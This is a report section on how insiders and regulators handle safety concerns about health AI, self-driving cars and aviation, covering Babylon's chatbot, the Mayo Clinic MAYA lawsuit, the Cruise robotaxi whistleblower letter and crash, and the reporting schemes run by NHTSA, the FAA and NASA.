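The CQC's *Listening, learning, responding to concerns*, published in 2023, found that the regulator's definition of whistleblowing had become "overly complex" and that staff did not share an understanding of it. An inspector who doesn't recognise a remark as whistleblowing may not record it as such. Most reports went to the CQC's national customer service centre, and staff who received a report any other way were supposed to forward it there. If they didn't, for example after a nurse confided in an inspector during a visit,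 the CQC risked having poor records and too little evidence of what it had done.

The reviewers also found that the CQC did not collect data on workers' protected characteristics, such as race and disability, so it couldn't tell whether it responded differently to different groups of staff.

The review used "speaking up" for any concern from a worker and kept "whistleblowing" for qualifying disclosures. The CQC's yearly figures now make the same distinction, so outsiders can at least see that about a quarter of workers' reports fall outside the legal definition of whistleblowing.

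The CQC's larger problems were with its inspections. In October 2024 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash, who chaired a regional health service board in London, found failings that made it harder for the CQC to identify poor care, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Final report into Care Quality Commission identifies “significant internal failings”*. These failings also affected whistleblowers, because the CQC responds to most of their reports through its assessments of services. Better handling of incoming calls can't make up for late or superficial assessments. In CQC's *Our annual report and accounts 2024/25 published*, from May 2026, its leaders still listed how it responds to concerns among the things they were determined to improve.

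### A pseudonymous doctor and Babylon's chatbot

Babylon Health, a British company, ran a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested possible causes. From 2017, a doctor calling himself Dr Murphy tested it with invented patients and posted videos of the results on Twitter. One invented patient was a 67-year-old smoker with pain in the centre of the chest, which can be a sign of a heart attack. But the chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disorder, MedCity News reported.

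Dr Murphy was the pseudonym of David Watkins, a cancer consultant at the Royal Marsden hospital in London. He had never worked for Babylon and needed no inside information. Anyone with the app could repeat his tests, so the pseudonym did not make his evidence much harder to check.

Anonymity still seems to have made Watkins easier to ignore. He contacted the MHRA, the UK's medical-device regulator, and received a reply in August 2019, but felt nobody was taking the necessary steps to protect patients. "As an anonymous entity, your voice isn't as strong," he told Pulse, a magazine for GPs. In February 2020 he gave his name at a Royal Society of Medicine event that Babylon also attended.

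That brought Watkins publicity and a personal attack in the same week. Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) recounts that Babylon called him a troll and accused him of posting more than 6,000 misleading attacks. Watkins told Prospect that his allegations were not false and that the company was trying to discredit someone who had raised concerns about patient safety. Iacobucci found in The BMJ that four regulators shared responsibility for AI in health care, but accountability was still lacking.

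British rules put Babylon's service in the same category as spectacles and sticking plasters, according to a press report summarised by Medical Brief. The MHRA had declined to comment publicly on specific companies, but after meeting Watkins in October 2020, two senior officials wrote to him setting out the agency's own concerns about the chatbot. The Health Service Journal saw the letter and reported on it, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. By March 2021, The Independent had also reported the MHRA's concerns (Lintern, 2021).

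About four years had passed since Watkins first alerted Babylon. A letter to one doctor may have reassured him that somebody was listening, but it did not help patients who used the app that winter. A short public warning could have reached them.

Watkins chose his test cases himself, so his videos showed that the chatbot could make dangerous mistakes but not how often it made them. Only insiders could have measured that, by comparing a random sample of Babylon's records of real consultations with doctors' diagnoses. Forbes reported in December 2018 that doctors on Babylon's staff had flagged problems with the software, including missed signs of serious illness. A regulator would have had a stronger case with both the insiders' information and Watkins's videos than with either alone.

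### Eto's lawsuit against the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital system based in Minnesota, hired Traci Tamiko Eto in December 2023 to direct research operations and bring its AI work into line with federal standards. She oversaw 36 employees. On 6 July 2026 she sued Mayo in federal court, alleging that it had forced her out for raising concerns. Mayo denies the allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

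Several of Eto's allegations concern Mayo's institutional review board, the committee that US rules require to vet research involving people. She says she warned in early 2024 that the board had not properly reviewed how Mayo removed identifying details from patients' data before sharing it. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), she alleges that her supervisor did not dispute the substance of her warning but objected that another review would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. She also alleges that in July 2024 a colleague approved the use of an experimental device in heart surgery without the board's review.

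Eto's most serious AI allegation concerns MAYA, a digital assistant. Digital Health Insights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the complaint. Eto says she reported in November 2024 that the team studying MAYA had exaggerated what it could do, deleted unfavourable results and put unapproved medical software into live clinical use. Ten other whistleblower reports allegedly accused people working on the study of trying to hide a 67% error rate. The complaint says two executives approved the study anyway and exempted it from the board's review, and that one of them told Eto he was unwilling to use the "political capital" needed to fix the problem.

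Eto took her concerns to Mayo's legal department in February 2025. She claims the retaliation began within days, when managers stopped inviting her to leadership meetings. An engineering director allegedly warned her that senior leaders wanted "to get rid of [her] ASAP". She says that in the spring managers told her she was a poor "cultural fit", pressed her to resign and put her on a formal performance plan. MedCity News (2026) reports that she lost her supervisory role in July and then went on medical leave. On 2 September, midway through her leave, Mayo told her it was eliminating her job in a round of cuts. According to the complaint, the cuts affected nobody else. Her employment ended on 1 December.

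*AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) reports Eto's claim that Mayo gave her a $7,000 raise and a note calling her a "valuable partner" in March 2025. If so, Mayo would find it harder to argue that her work had long been poor. But the raise came a month after her report to the legal department, which fits badly with her claim that the retaliation had already begun. Mayo may also have decided on the raise before it received the report. Dated payroll records and emails should establish the order of events more reliably than memories of the meetings.

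Mayo first responded that its research complied with the law and that privacy, security and transparency were part of its AI work. In late July it filed a 33-page memorandum disputing her claims, especially that it dismissed her because of discrimination. In August it told MPR News that it "categorically denies" the allegations (*‘If you’re not first, you’re last’*, 2026). It has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to a Post Bulletin report relayed by Paubox. A lawyer who handles similar cases told Digital Health Insights that they take two to three years "if they're fast".

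### What a 67% error rate could mean

The figure of two wrong answers in three isn't enough to judge how dangerous MAYA was. The published accounts of the complaint don't explain what MAYA was supposed to do in the study, what counted as an error or how many results the team examined, and they don't describe any injury to a patient. That error rate would be alarming in a tool that suggested drug doses, but it would matter less in one that drafted appointment letters if the study counted minor punctuation mistakes as errors.

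The alleged deletion is easier to judge. A team that secretly deleted bad results would have misled anyone relying on the study, whatever the true error rate. An investigator could compare the raw results with the version the team submitted, and check backups and access records to find out who removed what. The team may have had an innocent reason, such as repeating a faulty test run, but it should then have noted this in the study's records.

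Ten other reports sound like strong corroboration, but their value depends on whether the people behind them knew about the problem independently. In the earlier invented example, one detailed report raised the chance of a serious defect from 5% to 34% by multiplying the odds by ten. A second, independent report would multiply them by ten again:

odds after two reports = 50/950 × 10 × 10 = 100/19

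Two independent reports therefore raise the chance to 84%, and three raise it to 98%. But if ten people all heard the same figure from one colleague, their reports provide little more evidence than a single report would, so the chance stays close to 34%.

The public does not know who made the ten reports about MAYA, whether they gave their names, or whether they had seen the data themselves. All ten mention the same figure, which they may have read in the same results file or heard through the same rumour. A regulator could find out by asking each of them how they learned of it.

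### Whether a regulator knew

Eto's February 2025 report was internal. Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* says she filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in February 2026, after she lost her job. That agency enforces laws against discrimination at work and does not check medical software. In April, it gave her permission to sue.

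There appears to be no public record of her report or the ten others reaching a safety regulator. The FDA could have examined whether MAYA's software needed authorisation. The Department of Health and Human Services has one office that oversees research on people and another that enforces patient privacy rules. If all 11 reports stayed inside Mayo, none of these authorities would have had a reason to ask about MAYA.

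Eto's job was to find such problems, so she had an obvious reason to raise them internally first. She also did not have to approach a regulator to have a legal claim, because she is suing under the part of the False Claims Act that protects people who try to stop fraud against the government, including those who do so inside their organization. According to the complaint, federal and state governments provide about $498 million of Mayo's research funding, and Mayo must attest with each federal grant that it follows the rules on research and privacy. If it attested to this while bypassing its review board, it might have obtained public money by making a false statement. Thakur's suit against Ranbaxy relied on the same Act but concerned the fraud itself, while Eto is suing over how Mayo treated her.

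The lawsuit could end without anyone establishing whether MAYA was safe. Eto could win without proving a 67% error rate, as long as she reasonably believed that Mayo was misleading the government and Mayo punished her for trying to stop it. The two sides could also settle, and the study's data might then never become public.

In a second American case, a former executive of Verily, a health technology company, alleges that the company retaliated against him for reporting that AI systems had used patients' data without authorisation, according to K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare Employee Whistleblower and Retaliation Complaints* (2025). Francis Shen, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told MPR News that he would be "very surprised" not to see more such concerns reach the courts.

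David Singletary, whose company SubSalt helps hospitals use patient data securely, told MPR News that he worried more about delays to new cures than about hospitals taking unethical shortcuts. His concern is a reasonable argument for giving review boards more staff or shorter deadlines, but it doesn't excuse deleting results, which the hospital needs to decide whether a tool is ready.

### The UK's plans for reporting problems with medical AI

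In the UK, staff who use a faulty AI tool can already report it through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of side effects from medicines and problems with medical devices, including devices that contain AI. Many clinicians don't know this, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarises 761 responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Respondents widely supported a central reporting system.

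The commission, which the MHRA set up to advise on new rules, published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Recommendation 18 appears to be the most relevant to insiders. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, it calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information about how AI tools perform, and for better awareness of existing routes. HTN, a health technology news site, reported that the commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

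These measures should help a nurse who notices that a tool has started missing fractures, but it is less clear that they would help an engineer at the company that made it. A Yellow Card report usually describes something that happened when someone used a product, much like the reports about TruDi in the FDA's database. The engineer may know only that the tool failed a test and that managers released it anyway. To report that safely, she would need a channel that accepts evidence from inside the company and has something like the AI Office's secure inbox. Recommendation 18, as Mondaq describes it, does not specifically include such a channel.

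The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and plans to publish a timetable by spring 2027 (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). One of the MHRA's ten priorities for the next year is to strengthen accountability, including through "a culture of safety and reporting" (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, wants patients and professionals to have "easy routes to raise concerns" (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026). None of these commitments yet establishes who would receive an engineer's report or whether the engineer could send it anonymously.

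The commission also recommends letting manufacturers of AI devices agree with regulators in advance how a product may change after approval, as the FDA already allows. Such an agreement could make an insider's report easier to check. If the agreed plan required every update to pass a test on 5,000 scans, an engineer who knew that managers had skipped the test could report that specific breach, and the MHRA could ask the company for the results.

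## Insider reports about self-driving cars and aircraft

The clearest public case of an anonymous insider warning a safety regulator about an AI product involves Cruise, a self-driving car company in San Francisco that was mostly owned by General Motors. In May 2022, someone who claimed to work for Cruise wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the company's robotaxis were not ready for the public. Two weeks later, the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel.

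### The letter about Cruise

A letter about Cruise's self-driving cars reached the California Public Utilities Commission's whistleblower inbox on 19 May, according to Automotive News' *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022). The writer, who claimed to work on safety-critical systems, mainly complained that the cars stopped in traffic "with regularity", alone or in clusters, and might block emergency vehicles. Cruise called these stoppages vehicle retrieval events. Staff could sometimes steer a stranded car aside remotely, but in some cases the backup systems had also failed and the car stayed in its lane until it was towed.

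The writer also described Cruise as a "very chaotic environment" in which a documented safety concern had gone unaddressed for six months. They said employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" but were afraid to admit it because of what managers and investors expected. According to Automotive News, they also alleged that Cruise hid information about crashes from people who worked on critical safety systems. IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Robotaxis Face Review Amid Rising Concerns* (2022) reports a milder claim, that Cruise did not share the results of safety investigations with enough of its staff.

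The writer offered to help the CPUC verify their identity and employment, so they were willing to turn an anonymous report into a confidential one. *Whistleblower Complaint*, the CPUC's guide for insiders, warns that an inquiry may stall if the first message isn't detailed enough and the sender leaves no contact details. This writer's message was detailed enough, and they sent it from an email address that the agency could reply to.

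A Reddit post on 30 June made similar claims, partly in the same words, and said that the CPUC had not replied to a letter sent in May, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. If the same person wrote both, they waited 42 days before going public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the letter two weeks later. Smart Cities Dive noted that the *Journal* could not confirm that the writer worked at Cruise.

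Cruise replied that it had a transparent relationship with its regulators and was proud of its safety record, which several government agencies published. It also cited an internal survey of more than 2,000 employees that April, in which 94% of respondents agreed that "Safety is a top priority here". The survey doesn't answer the letter, because an engineer could believe that managers cared about safety and still think the cars needed another year of work. Some employees also may not have trusted their employer's survey enough to disagree.

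The CPUC confirmed that it had received the letter and was "looking into the concerns". According to The Detroit Bureau, a spokeswoman said the agency checks whether such complaints are valid and whether the company is following the rules, then decides whether to act. The CPUC did not say whether it had verified the writer's employment or replied, or whether the commissioners knew about the letter when they voted.

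### The vote on 2 June

The CPUC explained its decision in the 24-page *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), which does not mention the letter. The CPUC counted 29 timely comments on the draft, 23 in favour and six expressing concern or opposition. The comment period closed on 19 May, the day the letter arrived. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2022), dated its signed comments the same day, and the CPUC answered them at length in the resolution.

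The resolution doesn't mention the letter or describe any check of the whistleblower inbox before the vote. The commissioners may still have seen the letter, since an agency protecting a source would have reason to leave it out. An insider could hardly have filed a formal protest instead, because anyone who protests an application must also send the protest to the applicant.

The commissioners' rules gave them little reason to refuse the permit, even if they had read the letter. When a taxi drivers' group asked them to wait until they had investigated various incidents involving driverless cars, the commissioners answered that approval depended on a complete application and a reasonable passenger safety plan, not on how well the cars had performed. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for the cars' technical safety and had already approved them.

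The insider wrote to the CPUC, which may have less authority than the DMV over the main problem. The DMV requires companies to certify that they have a two-way link with each driverless car. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told WIRED that losing that link might violate Cruise's permits. It isn't known whether the CPUC passed the letter on.

The CPUC still had good reasons to follow up the report. It could suspend a permit at any time if unsafe behaviour became evident, and it had little data on how the cars performed. Driverless and test vehicles had covered fewer than two million miles in its pilot programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of those miles. The agency admitted that this was too little data to estimate the cars' net effect on safety.

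The CPUC could have tested the main claim by asking Cruise for a list of every unplanned stop since January. The list should have included an outage from the evening before the letter arrived, when Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the passengers or steer the cars out of the way. Cruise told WIRED that the cars had been able to move over by themselves. The request would not have exposed the writer, as long as the agency didn't use Cruise's internal name for the stoppages.

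The permit limited the danger by allowing Cruise to carry paying passengers only between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 miles per hour and outside the dense city centre. Cruise had proposed using up to 30 cars. Approving a small night-time service before finishing the inquiry was defensible, but it made the inquiry more important when Cruise later asked to expand.

### What became of the inquiry

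On 28 June, less than four weeks after the vote, nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a company server over 90 minutes, and as many as 20 of them caused a traffic jam downtown. In September, a CPUC spokesperson said the agency was working with companies to understand how often and under what conditions such stoppages happened (The Washington Times, 2022).

The CPUC does not appear to have published any finding about the letter. Its *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2022) for October lists only one formal enforcement case against a passenger transport company, Uber. The division also had 80 open investigations that it did not name. The inquiry into Cruise may have been one of them, or staff may already have closed it.

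In December 2022 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own investigation into Cruise. Ionescu (2022) reports in *Feds Launch Investigation Into Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the agency was concerned partly about cars stranded in intersections and passengers having to get out in traffic. No public evidence connects this investigation to the letter, and by then the problem was visible to anyone in San Francisco.

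Cruise applied that month to run its paid service across the whole city at all hours. San Francisco objected that 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between 29 May and 31 December, about three a week, and that most involved Cruise. The true number was probably higher, because not everyone stuck behind a stopped car calls 911.

The CPUC approved the expansion on 10 August 2023. Its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) calls the stops concerning but describes the incidents that San Francisco reported as "anecdotes", too weak as evidence to change the decision. That objection was reasonable, since calls from the public are a poor measure of how often cars fail. But the agency also conceded that its own reporting requirements might not reveal emerging safety problems. An apparent insider had told it 15 months earlier that such failures happened regularly, and Cruise would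 have had records showing how often.

### The October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with critical injuries. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K*. The CPUC had approved Cruise's wider service less than three months earlier. That approval was still on hold in February 2026, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

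The penalties that followed were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for the crash itself.

| Authority | What Cruise did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Left the dragging out of two crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | Gave NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution |
| CPUC | Withheld full details for 15 days | $112,500 |

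Cruise also told NHTSA that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the criminal settlement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The settlement was a deferred prosecution, in which the government drops the charge if the company meets agreed conditions.

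In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the state penalty could reach about $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000. The CPUC then asked in a ruling why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to that amount, a total of $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum penalty allowed. CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024) dates the decision accepting the settlement to 20 June.

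San Francisco had asked for an independent investigation, but the CPUC declined and relied on a report by a law firm that Cruise had hired, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The firm, Quinn Emanuel, still criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to telling regulators what they needed to know, according to Fortune (2024). Its report also quoted a text message, reproduced by Luu, in which one employee told another that their "leaders have failed us". By January 2024 the Justice Department was also investigating, Fortune (2024) reported. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

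### Which of the letter's claims held up

| Claim in the letter | Later evidence | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars regularly stopped in traffic | Outages on 18 May and 28 June 2022; 92 stops reported by callers, most involving Cruise | Yes |
| Remote control and backup systems sometimes failed | Staff lost the ability to steer any car on 18 May; Cruise says the cars moved over by themselves | Largely |
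| Stranded cars could block emergency vehicles | A Cruise car had delayed a fire engine in April 2022; the city described further cases | Yes |
| A safety concern went unaddressed for six months | None made public | Unknown |
| Cruise hid crash information from safety staff | None that settles it | Unknown |
| Employees generally thought the launch premature | One critical text message, sent after the 2023 crash | Unknown |

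The claims that were confirmed concerned events in public streets, which residents, firefighters and journalists could verify without Cruise's help. The others concerned Cruise's internal workings, and only someone with access to its records or staff could have checked them. WIRED heard a recording of Cruise's chief legal officer advising employees who weren't investigating a June 2022 crash to try to tune out news of crashes. The recording is consistent with Cruise limiting such information to a few people, but it isn't evidence that Cruise hid anything from staff who needed it.

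The letter's writer did not predict the October crash. The writer had complained about cars that stalled, but the pedestrian's injuries became worse because a car moved when it should have stayed still. The writer also did not accuse Cruise of misleading regulators, for which the company later paid penalties. A thorough inquiry in 2022 might have made Cruise more careful in its dealings with the CPUC, but whether it would have prevented the crash is speculation.

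### Rewards for insiders in the car industry

An insider at a car company can also report to NHTSA through a whistleblower programme that Congress created in 2015 for the industry's employees and contractors. The agency must generally keep their identities secret. If their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, NHTSA can award them between 10% and 30% of what the government collects.

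NHTSA made its first award in November 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2016 he had given the agency information about engines that could seize or catch fire. NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late. In 2020 the two companies agreed to penalties worth up to $210 million in total, of which $81 million was payable in cash. Kim received the maximum share:

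30% × $81 million = $24.3 million

The regulator knew who Kim was. Hyundai dismissed him in 2016, accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and he waited about five years for the money. Few people could plan a career change around such a distant and uncertain payment, but a lawyer might take a case for a share of it.

Congress had told NHTSA to write rules for the programme by mid-2017, but the agency did not issue the final rule until December 2024. Kim therefore received his award under the statute alone. The rule sets out how insiders submit information and claim an award, and how the agency decides the amount. No later award appears to have become public.

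To receive an award, an insider must normally have first reported the problem through the company's internal channel, if it has one that protects employees from retaliation. This makes it harder to stay anonymous, because someone who has complained internally under their own name will be an obvious suspect when NHTSA starts asking about the same defect. Exceptions include people who reasonably believe that using the channel would lead to retaliation or that the company already knows about the problem.

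Awards depend on the size of the penalty, which may have little to do with the danger. An eligible insider whose information led to Cruise's $1.5 million federal penalty would have received between $150,000 and $450,000. If the same person had reported the stranded cars and Cruise had promptly fixed the problem, there might have been no penalty and no award, even though the report would have protected more people. The programme therefore gives insiders a stronger reason to report companies that conceal defects than to report defects early.

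Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla technician in Norway, is the best-known insider in a driver-assistance case. He went to the press as well as to regulators. He gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt a large set of internal files, including thousands of custom
complaints about sudden acceleration and braking, and the paper reported on them in May 2023. Krupski said NHTSA had interviewed him. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation that had begun long before the leak, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. It isn't clear how much his information contributed. A recall alone brings in no penalty, so it could not have earned him an award.

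### The aviation hotline and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports of safety problems and violations. Its Office of Audit and Evaluation has handled both the hotline and complaints from industry whistleblowers. If an employee also alleges retaliation, the Department of Labor investigates that claim while the FAA investigates the safety problem. The safety investigation can therefore proceed even if the employee loses the retaliation claim.

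A regulator can act on a safety complaint years before the whistleblower's retaliation case is resolved. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, complained that the company had lost track of defective parts. In 2017 the FAA confirmed that at least 53 were missing and ordered Boeing to correct the problem. Barnett brought a retaliation case that year, and it was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

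On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair nearby rivets, and there was no record of who had removed or replaced it. An employee who had seen the work could have given regulators information that they could not have obtained by demanding documents.

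The FAA said in 2024 that it had received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing so far that year, up from 11 in all of 2023. Boeing said that employees' reports through its internal channel in January and February 2024 were more than 500% higher than in the same months of 2023.

The accident made employees more aware of the hotline, more confident that someone would listen and perhaps more willing to see an old irregularity as a danger. These changes must account for much of the increase in reports, since the factories can't have become 11 times as dangerous in a few months. The low total of 11 reports in 2023 is more worrying than the increase, because the weaknesses behind the accident already existed and few people had told the FAA about them.

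One reason may have been that employees distrusted Boeing's own reporting system. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered before the accident reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. It found that some employees doubted whether the company's reporting systems ensured open communication and protected them from retaliation. People who distrust a company's reporting system don't necessarily go to the regulator instead.

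Reviews suggest that the FAA also struggled to act on what it already knew. In October 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that the agency's processes were not effective at identifying and resolving problems in Boeing's production. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the FAA's weak enforcement and audit planning had contributed to the door-panel accident, because the agency had not ensured that Boeing fixed repeated failures in how it recorded the removal of parts.

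Both findings concern the supervision of factories more than the hotline, and they don't show how many of the 126 reports were true. But they suggest that if an agency already has evidence of a recurring fault and doesn't force the company to fix it, another employee's report of it may not change much.

### The reporting system that NASA runs

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects these accounts so that others can learn from them. The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

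The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

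The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the following year as a neutral recipient of the reports. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A pilot who sends a report to NASA includes a name and contact details on a separate strip. At least two analysts read the report, normally within three working days, and look for hazards that need urgent attention. They can telephone the pilot to ask what happened. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the pilot reported, keeping no copy of the name. The report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous only after the analysts have had a chance to ask questions.

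Before adding a report to its public database, NASA also removes or generalises details that could identify people or companies. It sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can correct them, and publishes lessons in its monthly newsletter, *Callback*. It does not investigate whether an individual report is true. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity through the system.

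Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because the FAA generally can't use these reports to punish them. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will still waive the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

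Like the FDA's device database, the system can't show how often a hazard occurs. A pilot who fears losing a licence has more reason to report than one who noticed a confusing chart. But one credible report is enough to show that an error is possible, and 20 similar reports from different airlines are a good reason to redraw the chart.

### Three designs compared

| | Inbox or hotline (CPUC, FAA) | Award programme (NHTSA) | Learning system (ASRS) |
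|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A specific danger that an authority could stop | A violation serious enough for a large penalty | Mistakes and near misses that could happen elsewhere |
| Does the recipient know the name? | Only if the sender gives it | Yes, before it pays | Briefly, then NASA removes it |
| Does anyone investigate the report? | The agency may | The agency may | No |
| What the reporter gains | Possibly a correction | Possibly money | Protection from some penalties |
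| What the public learns | Often nothing | The penalty, if there is one | The lesson, without names |
| Main weakness | The agency can ignore a report unseen | Years of waiting, and no award without a penalty | Cannot make a particular company change |

The Cruise letter shows how much the choice matters. The CPUC's inbox was a reasonable place to send it, because the agency could have questioned the company or delayed the vote. But sending it there gave the writer no assurance of a reply, and nobody outside the CPUC can tell whether the agency did either.

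A report to NHTSA's award programme would have reached an agency that could order a recall. The writer might have received money if the case had ended in a large penalty, but the stoppages alone seem unlikely to have led to one. The federal rules required companies to report certain crashes, but not cars that blocked a lane without crashing.

A system like NASA's would have been the best way to handle the stoppages as a technical problem. Analysts could have phoned the writer, removed the writer's and company's names, and warned every robotaxi operator that a lost server connection might strand a whole fleet and disable remote control at the same time. Other companies could have tested for that fault within weeks. However, the published warning would not have shown the CPUC that the fault was at the company whose permit it was about to approve.

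Aviation can use all of these approaches because they serve different purposes. A mechanic who finds a confusing instruction can report it to NASA, and one whose manager orders staff to ignore the instruction can call the FAA. NASA's system also depends on keeping reporters' names from the FAA, since pilots would stop reporting their own mistakes if the regulator could identify them. An agency that wanted reports of people's own mistakes and of other people's misconduct would probably need a separate recipient for each.
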